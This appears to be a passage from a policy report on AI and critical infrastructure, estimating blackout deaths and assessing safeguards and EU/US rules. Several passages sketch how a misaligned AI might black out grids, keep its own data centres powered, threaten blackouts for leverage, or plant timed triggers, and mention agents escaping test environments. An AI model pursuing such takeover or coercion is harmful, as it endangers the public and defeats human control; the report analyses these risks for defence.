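People who depend on machines at home are in danger first. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, such as a dialysis machine or an oxygen supply. When the battery runs out, that person may need to go to a hospital, but ambulances are slower when traffic lights are out, and the phones may not work.

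Others die from improvised sources of power, heat or light. A generator or fuel-burning heater run indoors can poison them with carbon monoxide, or a candle can start a fire. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) reports that such causes account for four of the eight official deaths from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

In a power cut, tall buildings lose their lifts and often their water. New York buildings with more than six floors need pumps to supply drinking water, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. A man of 75 with a weak heart might have to carry water up fourteen flights of stairs, and his pharmacy would probably be closed. Unsafe water usually takes longer to kill, because people have to drink it, fall ill and fail to get treatment.

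The death toll also depends heavily on the weather. Texas eventually attributed 246 deaths to the freeze of February 2021, 161 of them from cold, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022). Another 25 people died when existing illnesses got worse, for example because they missed dialysis, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Dangerous roads killed 22, most of whom would probably have died even if the power had stayed on.

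### Counting deaths that nobody recorded

Officials normally count deaths by asking what caused each one. The Texas health department counted a death only if a medical certifier had verified its link to the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). This method would probably miss a man who has a heart attack climbing the stairs because the lift is out, since his death certificate is unlikely to mention the lift.

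Researchers can instead estimate excess deaths. They fit a statistical model to deaths in earlier years, use it to predict how many people would have died in that place and season without the disaster, and subtract the prediction from the number who did die. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Spain had 147 excess deaths over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with 3,630 deaths recorded and 3,483 predicted.

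This figure is uncertain because deaths vary from day to day by chance. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. A blackout could kill 100 people in a country the size of Spain without clearly raising the total number of deaths. The method also includes any excess deaths from other causes on the same days, and it counts the death of someone who lost ten years of life the same as that of someone who would have died the following week.

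### New York and Texas

In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) modelled daily deaths in New York from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and longer trends. During the 2003 blackout, accidental deaths rose by 122% and all other deaths by 25%. Accidents are a small share of all deaths, so they account for only 12 of the 90 excess deaths, compared with 38 from heart and circulatory disease.

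Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August after the blackout. It would have fallen below normal if the blackout had only brought deaths forward by a few days, so most of the victims probably lost more than a few days of life.

The best-known estimate for Texas, by BuzzFeed News, is that 702 more people than expected died in the week ending 20 February 2021, with a range of 426 to 978, according to KUT (2021). That is almost three times the state's final count. Neighbouring states that had the storm but no mass power cuts showed no similar rise, which suggests that the outages caused much of the increase. Three independent experts reviewed the analysis, though it did not appear in a scientific journal. Experts told The Texas Tribune (2022) that nobody may ever be able to account for every death.

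### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Puerto Rico's first official death count after Hurricane Maria in 2017 was 64. According to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, this count was far too low because the island had not adopted the federal procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. A later study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government put the number at 2,975. A review of the competing estimates concluded that 3,000 to 3,500 people may have died by early spring 2018.

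Estimates differ partly because researchers chose different periods and methods, and because many people left the island. If a tenth of the population leaves, researchers should expect roughly a tenth fewer deaths, and they will underestimate the excess if they don't adjust for this. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* reports that excess deaths from Maria were up to 70 times the official counts, which would mean about 4,500 deaths if the comparison is with the first count of 64.

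None of these figures counts only the deaths caused by the power cut. Maria also flooded homes and blocked roads, so a study of total deaths can't show how many people would have lived if the power had stayed on.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

The Iberian blackout came in mild weather and without a storm, so the effect of the power cut itself is easier to separate from other causes of death. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained three models on deaths from 2010 to 2024 and used the one that best predicted deaths on ordinary days. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300, mostly among women aged 85 and over. In Portugal they estimated six excess deaths, with a range from 65 fewer deaths than expected to 73 more.

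The two studies counted largely the same deaths, so this result does little to confirm the 147 excess deaths that García-García and colleagues had found. The studies' findings also differed on which age group was worst affected. García-García and colleagues compared their result with similar spring days in six years and found it was the twelfth highest of 162. An excess at least that large therefore occurs on about one such day in fourteen, usually without a blackout.

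Konstantinoudis and Riou's results for smaller groups are another reason for caution. On the day of the blackout, 28 fewer Portuguese people over 84 died than their model predicted, and the range for that result excluded zero. The blackout is unlikely to have saved them, so chance or an error in the model probably explains it. Either could also have produced part of the Spanish excess.

Over the whole week, the estimate of excess deaths in Spain fell to 72, with an uncertainty range that easily included zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. But including four nearly normal days also adds random variation, which makes a real effect harder to see.

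### Does a longer blackout kill faster?

Dividing the deaths by the person-days without power makes the four disasters easier to compare.

| Outage | Typical length | Million person-days without power | Official deaths | Excess deaths | Excess deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 10 hours | 19 | 7 | 167 | 9 |
| New York City, 2003 | 1 day | 8 | 6 | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to 5 days | 31 | 246 | 702 | 22 |
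| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3 months | 300 | 64 (first count) | 2,975 | 10 |

The person-day figures are rough. They are calculated by assuming that 8 million people lost power for a day in New York and that 3.3 million lost it for an average of 90 days in Puerto Rico. In Texas, about 12 million people lost power at some point over five days, and customers went without nearly 1,000 gigawatt-hours, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. At the American average of 32 kilowatt-hours per person per day, that is 31 million person-days. Texans were using more electricity than usual in the cold, so the true number of person-days is probably lower and the death rate higher.

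On an ordinary day, about 25 people in every million die. Ten extra deaths per million is therefore an increase of about 40%.

Three of the four rates are close to ten, even though the Puerto Rican outage lasted about two hundred times as long as the Spanish one. This is weak evidence that the rate stays constant. The places and the weather differed, and this measure can make a short outage look deadlier than it is. If a ten-hour power cut disrupts home nursing for two days, the calculation still divides the deaths by ten hours.

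Nursing homes in Florida give a better comparison, because some lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 and others kept it. In *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, residents of homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within seven days and about 10% more likely to die within thirty. If deaths are normally spread evenly, the extra deaths equal 1.75 days of normal deaths after the first week and three days' worth after thirty days, so more than half of them came in the first week.

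That pattern fits an outage that ends while areas outside it still function. Power comes back, relatives take people in, and lorries bring fuel and water. The rate could rise if no help came and the outage outlasted the stocks that hospitals and households rely on. None of the four disasters shows how quickly that would happen.

### A hundred million people for a week

In GovAI's scenario, 100 million people lose power for a week, which is 700 million person-days without power. At ten deaths per million person-days, about 7,000 people would die. The bottom of the range for Spain would give about 1,000 deaths, and the top of the range for Texas about 22,000. In an ordinary week, about 17,500 people die in a population that size, so the high figure would more than double the death rate.

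At $13 million per life, 7,000 deaths would add about $91 billion to the cost of the blackout, nearly as much as the scenario's $100 billion of economic damage. At the scenario's death rate, the blackout would kill 2,000 people in two days, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Its financial losses would take about two weeks to reach that threshold.

The true number could easily fall outside the range. The Texan rate comes from very cold weather and the Spanish one from a mild spring, and an attacker or a misaligned AI could choose the season. Hospitals are the main reason to fear a higher number. The imaginary hospital described earlier had enough diesel for 48 hours, longer than the blackouts in Spain and New York lasted but much less than a week. With 100 million people affected, the nearest fuel depot with power might be hundreds of kilometres away.

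Fewer people might die if engineers could ration power. A few hours of electricity a day would let people charge medical devices, fill water tanks and warm their homes. Two people who each have power for half the day are safer than one who always has it and one who never does, but the calculation counts both cases as one person without power.

### Would a year without power kill most Americans?

A much larger figure, that 90% of Americans could die in a year-long national blackout, comes from discussion of electromagnetic pulses (EMPs). A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground produces such a pulse, which can damage electronics across a wide area. In 2001 Congress set up a commission, often called the EMP Commission, to study the danger.

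The figure came from a novel, *One Second After*, in which a single weapon shuts down the country's infrastructure and 90% of the population is dead within a year. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett, who had championed the commission, described an advance copy at a July 2008 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether the story was realistic, and Graham replied that it was "in the correct range".

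Graham admitted that nobody had experience of such a collapse. He reasoned that 10% of Americans, or 30 million people, was probably about how many the country could support as a basically rural economy. Lowell Wood, another member, also expected most Americans to die if the power stayed off for more than a year, but he compared the result with the 1880s, according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. The country had about 31 million people in 1860 and 50 million in 1880, so using 1880 instead of 1860 for comparison raises the estimated number of survivors by about 20 million.

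Neither comparison shows how many people the land could feed. The United States of 1860 exported food and its population was growing fast, so it was not at its limit. Modern crops and medical knowledge would also help survivors. But farmers in 1860 had horses, hand tools and the skill to use them, and they didn't have to survive a first winter in which almost 300 million other people were short of food. The estimate assumes that hardly any power, fuel or foreign food arrives for a year.

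Applying the rate of ten deaths per million person-days to 300 million people for a year gives about 1.1 million deaths, compared with 270 million in the novel. The smaller figure isn't reliable either, because it assumes food keeps arriving, as it did in all four disasters. The larger figure would require most of the country to starve or die of disease. The number of deaths would depend mainly on how soon engineers restored enough electricity to pump water and fuel and to transport food.

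Critics have mostly attacked the claim that one weapon could cause such a blackout. According to AlterNet's *The Next Fake Threat* (2005), the physicist Richard Garwin and the former Pentagon testing chief Philip Coyle doubted that a small bomb could produce a pulse as strong as a thermonuclear one. Critics could cite the American test Starfish Prime, in which a bomb more than a hundred times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima put out only about 1% of the streetlamps on the Hawaiian island of Oahu.

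But Bartlett told the hearing that radios with vacuum tubes are a million times less susceptible than modern electronics, so a test from that era may understate the danger now. The physicist Yousaf Butt later called the commission's warning about terrorists and rogue states "overblown", and defenders of the commission published a rebuttal in The Space Review. Settling this dispute about physics would still leave the number of deaths unknown.

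Graham told the hearing that a widespread, well-coordinated cyberattack could also have catastrophic consequences. But an AI that attacked through software would leave most electronics undamaged, so engineers could use them to restart the grid. The AI would still have to destroy transformers or stop crews from making repairs to keep the whole country without power for a year.

### Could infrastructure failure threaten humanity as a whole?

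Losing infrastructure could end modern society in many places, but it would be unlikely to kill everyone. Even if 90% of the people in every country died, about 800 million would survive. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, and many of them grow their own food.

In 2025 a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It then examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, but not whether it would try.

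The researchers concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably still leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. They thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It might also make the planet uninhabitable by having a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases produced in secret.

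According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. These are extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people, because society would collapse before the last survivors died. The team judged that this would be immensely difficult but not impossible, and Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If he is right, a malfunction in a power grid's AI could cause a disaster but not human extinction.

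RAND didn't examine infrastructure failure as a separate route to extinction. Its reasoning suggests that this route is weak, because killing everyone through a blackout would be at least as hard as through nuclear war. But RAND studied its three main threats largely separately, and an AI could combine them with an attack on infrastructure. A blackout during a pandemic would stop vaccine factories and laboratories, but it would also ground aircraft that might spread the disease.

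An AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. Governments have usually taken territory by defeating enough of the resistance that the rest gave in, and an AI might do the same by attacking communications and electricity supplies while people were trying to stop it. It might also gain more by threatening a blackout than by causing one.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists a crippling cyberattack on infrastructure among the dangers of rogue AI, alongside biological and chemical weapons and the centralisation of power. Axios says an AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

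### An AI needs electricity too

Of RAND's requirements, the hardest for an AI to meet by attacking infrastructure is the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers", as worded in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). An AI runs on computers that need electricity and cooling, and people supply the fuel, spare parts and repairs.

Backup generators don't solve this for long. A 100-megawatt data centre whose generators burn 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour would need 27,000 litres an hour, or about 22 large tanker lorries a day. In a national blackout, those deliveries would need working fuel depots, drivers and passable roads, and hospitals would need the same diesel.

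A capable AI could try to keep its own power supply by blacking out cities while leaving a few power stations connected to its data centres, or by moving its work to countries that still had power. But people could easily find the data centres that still had power in a blacked-out region, and could cut their cables. To be safe from this, the AI would need robots or loyal people to guard the sites, run the power stations and eventually make new chips.

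This dependence gives an AI a strong reason to keep the grid running until it can do without people, but only if the AI plans ahead. A malfunctioning dispatch agent could cut off power to a region that includes its own data centre, and engineers would then have to restore it without the agent's help.

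## What limits the damage, and what do the rules require?

Engineers can limit the damage a misbehaving AI does, though they can't guarantee that an AI will never misbehave. In the formula for harm, n × (e + c × T), an independent safety layer reduces e, the damage each unit does. Narrow permissions, separated networks, varied suppliers and staged updates mostly reduce n, the number of units that fail together. Manual fallback and restart drills shorten T, the time units stay out of service. These measures are all older than today's AI, and most of the evidence for them comes from failures that didn't involve AI.

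### Independent safety layers

The float switch on the water tank responds to the water level, not the reason for an order, so it works equally well against malfunction, misalignment and misuse. Engineers rate protective layers like this by how often they fail when needed. A safety instrumented system at the second of the four standard levels fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times. If an AI controller gives an order once a year that would overfill the tank, and the layer fails one time in 100, the tank overflows about once a century.

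That holds only if the safety layer is independent of the controller. If whatever misled the controller also disabled the safety layer one time in twenty, the tank would overflow about once every 17 years.

In 2017 attackers used malicious software called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Some of the controllers detected an error and shut the plant down safely, and staff investigating the shutdown found the intrusion. The attackers could get at the controllers only because the controllers were on a network and, reportedly, because someone had left a physical key in the position that allows reprogramming. CISA lists the bypassing of safety processes among the main risks of adding AI to control systems.

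These layers require extra sensors, wiring and testing, and they cause some needless shutdowns. They also protect equipment better than they protect customers. In the Iberian blackout, power plants disconnected to prevent damage to their equipment, and each disconnection made the blackout harder to stop.

### Narrow permissions

Suppose the agent that opened breakers at twenty substations could do so at only one substation every ten minutes. It would need more than three hours to reach all twenty. If staff noticed and stopped the agent after the third, 75,000 people would lose power instead of half a million. The limit would also slow the agent in a real emergency, but load-shedding relays would still act within seconds without the agent.

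A limit on how often agents can act has to apply to all of them together. If twenty utilities each had a copy of the same agent, and each copy could open one breaker every ten minutes, twenty breakers could open at once without any copy exceeding its limit.

There is little evidence that such limits work. In RAND's model of the grid, limiting the size of each player's moves prevented the collapse but also removed much of the benefit. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments, which shows that a restriction is only as reliable as the system that enforces it.

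CISA adds some inexpensive precautions. Utilities should log an AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an employee's. Contracts should let the utility decide when to disable AI features and require the supplier to tell customers if it finds that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action. A quick warning could let twenty utilities switch off the same faulty agent before the hot afternoon that would trigger the fault.

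### Separated networks

An AI that only gives advice needs data from the control network but doesn't need to send commands into it. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. A utility can enforce this with a one-way link, which has a transmitter on the control side and only a receiver on the AI's side.

A one-way link blocks an AI that has broken into the business network, but it doesn't stop an AI that misleads a dispatcher. It is also inconvenient, because the supplier can't repair equipment remotely and a person has to enter every recommendation by hand.

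Control systems kept off the internet are rarely isolated completely. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, although the plant's controls were not connected to the internet. It probably got in on a USB stick. Separation still limits the damage, because an attacker who has to wait for someone to carry in a USB stick will find it difficult to hit many sites at once.

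Some carmakers put a gateway between the entertainment system and the brakes. Consumer Watchdog accepted that this makes an attack harder, but argued that the gateway's own hardware and software give hackers more places to look for flaws. It wanted carmakers to isolate the brakes and steering completely from anything online.

A driverless car can't do without a connection for long, but its emergency braking could run on separate software that only a technician with a cable can change. Technicians could make these updates at the depots where robotaxis charge. At half an hour per car, fifty technicians could update Waymo's 4,488 cars in about 45 working hours. Updating ten million cars this way would take five million hours of labour, so a company with that many cars would be tempted to update them over the air.

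### Varied suppliers

If four suppliers each provide a quarter of a grid's inverters, a faulty update from one supplier affects only a quarter of them. But the utility then needs four sets of spare parts, tests and training. The protection is also weaker than it looks, because programs written separately often share faults and AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

It is hard to find out how varied the equipment on a grid is. In *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*, a RAND submission to the US Department of Energy, Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched American import records for signs of dependence. For nuclear reactors, hydraulic turbines and production well equipment, the top foreign supplier accounted for more than 95% of imports in 2025. They also flagged large transformers, which already took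 years to obtain.

These are shares of imports, not of equipment in use, and trade data can't show whether machines from different factories run the same software. The figures are a better guide to how hard damaged equipment would be to replace than to how much equipment would fail together.

### Staged updates

Suppose a new release of driving software has a fault that disables any car running it within a day. Sending it to all 4,488 Waymo cars at once would disable the whole fleet. If Waymo instead updates 1% of the cars first and waits a day, about 45 fail, a hundredth as many, and the rest never receive the release.

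The CrowdStrike failure was almost an ideal case for releasing an update in stages, because the computers crashed as soon as they loaded it. If the company had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages.

Small trials often miss rarer faults, like the one behind Waymo's freeway entries. If each car has a chance p of showing the fault on a given day, the chance that a trial of n cars over d days catches it is:

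chance of catching the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × d)

| Daily chance per car | 45 cars for one day | 45 cars for a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 36% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 27% |

The formula assumes that a fault is equally likely to appear on any day, but some faults appear only after a system has run for a long time. In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 left powered on for 248 days could lose all its main electrical power. A counter in the software of its generator control units would overflow, and units that had started together would shut down together. A trial lasting a few weeks would not have found this fault.

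Releasing an update in stages still helps a little with a counter like that, because the first cars to get the update would also be the first to fail, and the company could restart the others in time. A fault tied to a calendar date appears in every car at the same moment, however gradually the company released the software, so the company would get no such warning.

An attacker or a misaligned AI could arrange this deliberately. Consumer Watchdog warned of "sleeper" malware that activates at a set time or on an outside signal. Testers can set a car's clock forward, but they would have to try the right date, and they can't send a signal they don't know about.

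The company could keep half its fleet one version behind. Then a trigger hidden in the newest release would affect only half the cars. But the older half would lack the newest safety fixes, and this wouldn't help if the trigger had been in the code for several versions.

The main drawback of releasing an update in stages is delay. Waymo took 12 days to send out its school bus correction, and during that time some cars still had the flaw. A company may reasonably decide that releasing an urgent security fix slowly is more dangerous than releasing it quickly.

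### Manual fallback and restart drills

The speed of a manual recovery depends mostly on how many people are available. Suppose crews have to visit 100 substations to close breakers, and each visit takes an hour, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in 10 hours, while three would need more than 33. A utility that cuts crews because its computers rarely fail saves on wages every year, but takes longer to restore power when the computers do fail. In 2015, Ukraine's crews restored power by hand within about six hours.

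Operators who stop using an AI can often return to conventional automation, the fixed logic that the AI replaced, instead of working by hand. CISA advises them to make sure they can do this. They should decide beforehand how badly the AI has to perform before they switch, and write the steps for bypassing it into their emergency procedures. The fallback works only if they have kept the old system in working order.

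A control room could also turn its AI off for one day a month so that staff practise working without it. If a forecasting model saves a utility $10 million a year, those twelve days would cost about $330,000. That seems cheap for finding out whether staff can still manage, though nobody appears to have measured how much practice they need.

NERC's standards require American grid operators to have a plan for restoring the grid after a complete shutdown and to test each black-start power plant at least once every three years. A plant that passes can still fail to start in a disaster. During the Texas freeze of 2021, many of the state's black-start plants had outages. If the grid had collapsed completely, operators would have had fewer ways to restart it than their plan assumed.

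A person can drive a stranded Waymo car away, but a Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel, so a crew may have to tow it.

### Should anyone be able to stop a whole fleet?

On a power grid, a stop switch can disconnect the AI and leave the breakers as they are. Customers keep their electricity as long as people or simpler software take over. In a driverless car, the AI is the driver, so disconnecting it means the car has to stop too.

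In 2019, Consumer Watchdog proposed a "kill switch", a physical switch costing about 50 cents that would let an owner disconnect her car from the internet. The engine, brakes and steering would keep working. At that price, the parts for the 17 million new cars sold in the United States each year would cost $8.5 million.

Such a switch would stop new commands from reaching the car, but it would not remove malicious software already installed and set to activate on a certain date. It would also block the carmaker's remote repair. Few owners would use it in the first minutes of an attack, so it would probably be more useful afterwards, when people needed to know whether they could safely drive. Cutting a driverless taxi's connection might stop it much as a stop command would, since the cars in Wuhan apparently stopped because they lost their link to the servers.

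A hacker, a careless employee or a misaligned AI could use a switch that halts a fleet and stop a city's traffic at rush hour, when stopped cars do the most harm. On the rough figures used earlier, delaying a million people by two hours costs about $40 million, while a disaster in which all of Waymo's moving cars drove dangerously would cause deaths valued at $120 million to $2.3 billion. If the switch prevented the whole disaster, it would be worth having as long as it caused fewer than about 3 to 58 false halts for each disaster prevented. If someone pressed it only after half the deaths had occurred, the acceptable number of false halts would halve.

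The speed of a decision to halt the fleet matters a great deal, and so does how the cars stop. Telling cars to pull over at the next safe place blocks far fewer roads than telling them to brake in the lane, but it leaves a dangerous car moving for longer. A company could also require two people to approve a halt, or let each person stop the cars in only one district. Either measure would make misuse harder, but would also slow down a justified halt.

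The switch would need its own communication channel as well. If it used the same servers as ordinary commands, a faulty update could disable it, and an AI that controlled those servers could ignore it. But a second channel would give attackers another way in, and it would have to reach every car.

### European rules for AI in infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act has been law since August 2024, but its main duties for AI in infrastructure do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for the category that includes critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for AI built into certain products already covered by EU safety laws now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has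 been published*.

Once the duties apply, companies that supply "high-risk" AI will have to manage its risks, keep automatic logs and design it so that a person can oversee it and stop it in a safe state. They will also have to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

These duties may not apply to much of the AI on a power grid. The infrastructure category covers only AI intended as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the European Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway". One example the Commission gives of a qualifying system is an AI fire alarm in a cloud computing centre.

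According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 55*, safety components directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the system to function. A literal reading would include an AI that watches for dangerous water pressure but exclude one that decides how much each power station produces, although a mistake by the second could cut off far more people. The Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people. The final guidelines will have to settle which reading applies.

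Another part of the Act deals more directly with the risk of one source causing many failures. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose AI models have had to assess and reduce risks that could spread across the EU, and to report serious incidents. These rules would cover a large language model that runs agents at twenty utilities, but normally not a small specialised model for forecasting demand, even if every utility in Europe used it.

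### What Montana removed from its law

As introduced in 2025, Montana's Senate Bill 212 would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to keep the ability to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The operator would also have had to test a fallback plan and review it every year, according to the Montana Legislature's text of the original bill. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill.

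The remaining requirements are much weaker. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. The operator writes the policy after deploying the AI, and the law sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal rules also meets the requirement.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits government restrictions on computing. It covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but it never defines that term. It also excludes tools that give information or recommendations in ordinary language, if they have an acceptable use policy. An AI model that wrongly advised a dispatcher to open breakers might therefore fall outside the law.

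### American guidance and grid standards

CISA's advice on AI in control systems is voluntary, but it covers more of the measures above than any of the binding rules do. CISA acknowledges that the technical standards for AI were mostly written for office computing, and that AI may be unable to meet the safety certifications that control systems need. CSIS wants NIST to help by adapting its voluntary AI framework to jobs such as load forecasting and fault detection.

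NERC's cybersecurity standards are binding on the high-voltage grid. They are not specific to AI, but one of them directly addresses shared failure by requiring stricter protection for a control system at a large power plant if it could disrupt generating units totaling 1,500 megawatts or more within 15 minutes. The threshold is in effect based on how much one system can take down, which is n in the formula.

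That test counts only the units at one plant. If twenty 400-megawatt plants used the same AI agent, a single flaw would put 8,000 megawatts at risk, even though no plant would reach the threshold alone.

### The emergency order on foreign grid equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment on the American power grid. His order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), gives as reasons that equipment could contain hidden means of remote access and that a foreign country could cut off supplies. It covers transformers, inverters, batteries, control systems and safety instrumented systems, along with their software and remote connections.

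The executive order on bulk power system equipment bans a purchase only if the Energy Secretary finds that it involves a supplier linked to a hostile or sanctioned country and creates an unacceptable risk. The secretary can also order a utility to isolate, disconnect or remove equipment it already has, after considering whether that would endanger the power supply. Detailed rules were due by 24 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026).

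Trump issued a similar order in 2020. The Biden administration revoked the one ban made under it and later let the emergency lapse, according to National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment*. According to the article, it is doubtful whether emergency powers allow the government to make a utility remove equipment that no foreigner still has an interest in.

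The order is a reasonable response to the danger that a foreign manufacturer could switch off thousands of inverters at once. But it leaves out equipment used only in local distribution, which probably includes most rooftop solar. Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* lists batteries connected to local networks as an unresolved question and notes that separate communications rules may also apply to inverters.

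Industry groups support the ban's aim but argue that the government should restrict equipment by what it does, not where it comes from (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). They have a commercial interest in cheap imports, but their argument has merit, because American inverters that accept unchecked commands from their maker's server can also all fail together.

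The order could make shared failures larger. If it excluded two of four equal suppliers and the other two took over their customers, a faulty update from one of them would affect half the grid's inverters instead of a quarter. Replacing equipment too quickly could also cause shortages. The National Law Review expects nervous utilities and lenders to avoid more suppliers than the rules require.

### Rules for cars and driverless fleets

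Two United Nations regulations set the main international rules for vehicle software. The EU, Japan and several other countries apply them. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to manage the risk of hacking, including attacks through its own servers, for as long as its vehicles are in use. Researchers found that kind of weakness at Kia. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to know which software each vehicle has, protect updates against tampering and check whether they affect safety. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to go back to the old version or reach a safe state.

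The last of these safeguards helps when an update is interrupted, but it helps less when an update installs correctly but contains a mistake, like the one that made some Jeep Wranglers lose power on the road. Neither regulation limits how many cars can receive new software at the same time.

The United States does not apply these regulations, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. But a Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans passenger cars with certain connection or automated driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to connection hardware from model year 2030. This makes it harder for a foreign government to command millions of American cars through a supplier. The rule does not address mistakes by American companies, such as those that caused every shared fault in Waymo's recalls.

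California regulates driverless fleets more closely. Its 2018 rules for testing without a driver already required a communication link to each car, training for the remote staff who monitor the cars, and a plan telling police and firefighters how to deal with them. The state can also suspend a company's permit or restrict it, as it did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

Another California law, in effect since July 2026, lets police give a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. Companies must also run a telephone line for emergency services and fit their cars with a device that lets officers speak to company staff. Emergency officials can mark an area by electronic message, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

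That last power could have helped in the San Francisco blackout, when the mayor had to text Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire engine. But the two-minute limit applies only to sending the order, not to clearing the streets. A car that has lost its connection won't receive the order, and one stuck behind other cars can't obey it. The law also sets no minimum number of remote staff, so it doesn't address the shortage that caused much of the trouble that evening. Such duties don't guarantee that people on the road can reach the company, either. In November, highway patrol officers still had to block a Waymo car with their own vehicles.

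### Which rules deal with many units failing together?

Most of these rules apply to one product, plant or company at a time. Several reduce the chance that an attacker could command many units, but fewer address an unintentional error that all the units share.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | One faulty unit | Many units failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Testing, logs and human oversight | Reports of serious disruption; no limit on how many sites use one model |
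| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force | Little direct effect | The developer must assess risks that spread across the EU |
| Montana's 2025 law | In force | A written risk policy | Nothing specific |
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Fallback and human approval | Separated networks and warnings from suppliers |
| NERC's cybersecurity standards | In force | Protection for each control system | Stricter where one system can disrupt 1,500 megawatts at a plant |
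| US order on grid equipment | In force, with detailed rules due on 24 December | Removal of risky equipment | Targets foreign remote control, not shared mistakes |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | In force in the EU, Japan and elsewhere | Secure updates and a safe state if installation fails | Carmakers must protect their servers; no duty to stage updates |
| US rule on connected cars | Software ban begins with model year 2027 | Little direct effect | Targets Chinese and Russian control, not shared mistakes |
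| California's driverless rules | In force | Remote link, notices to the company and a way for officers to speak to its staff | Officials can order a fleet out of an area; the state can restrict the whole fleet |

American recall law also covers whole fleets, but it usually takes effect only after some of the cars have shown the flaw, so it offers little protection against a fault that appears in all of them on the same day.

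A rule modelled on NERC's threshold could help with that. Any software release or command that could reach more than, say, 500 moving cars would need a trial on a small part of the fleet, approval by a second person and a tested way to reverse it. Regulators would have to exempt urgent safety restrictions. Without that exemption, the rule would have delayed the freeway limits that Waymo sent to its whole fleet in about two days. Regulators would also have to count all cars running the same software together, since a separate threshold for each company would miss a supplier's driving system spread across ten companies' fleets.
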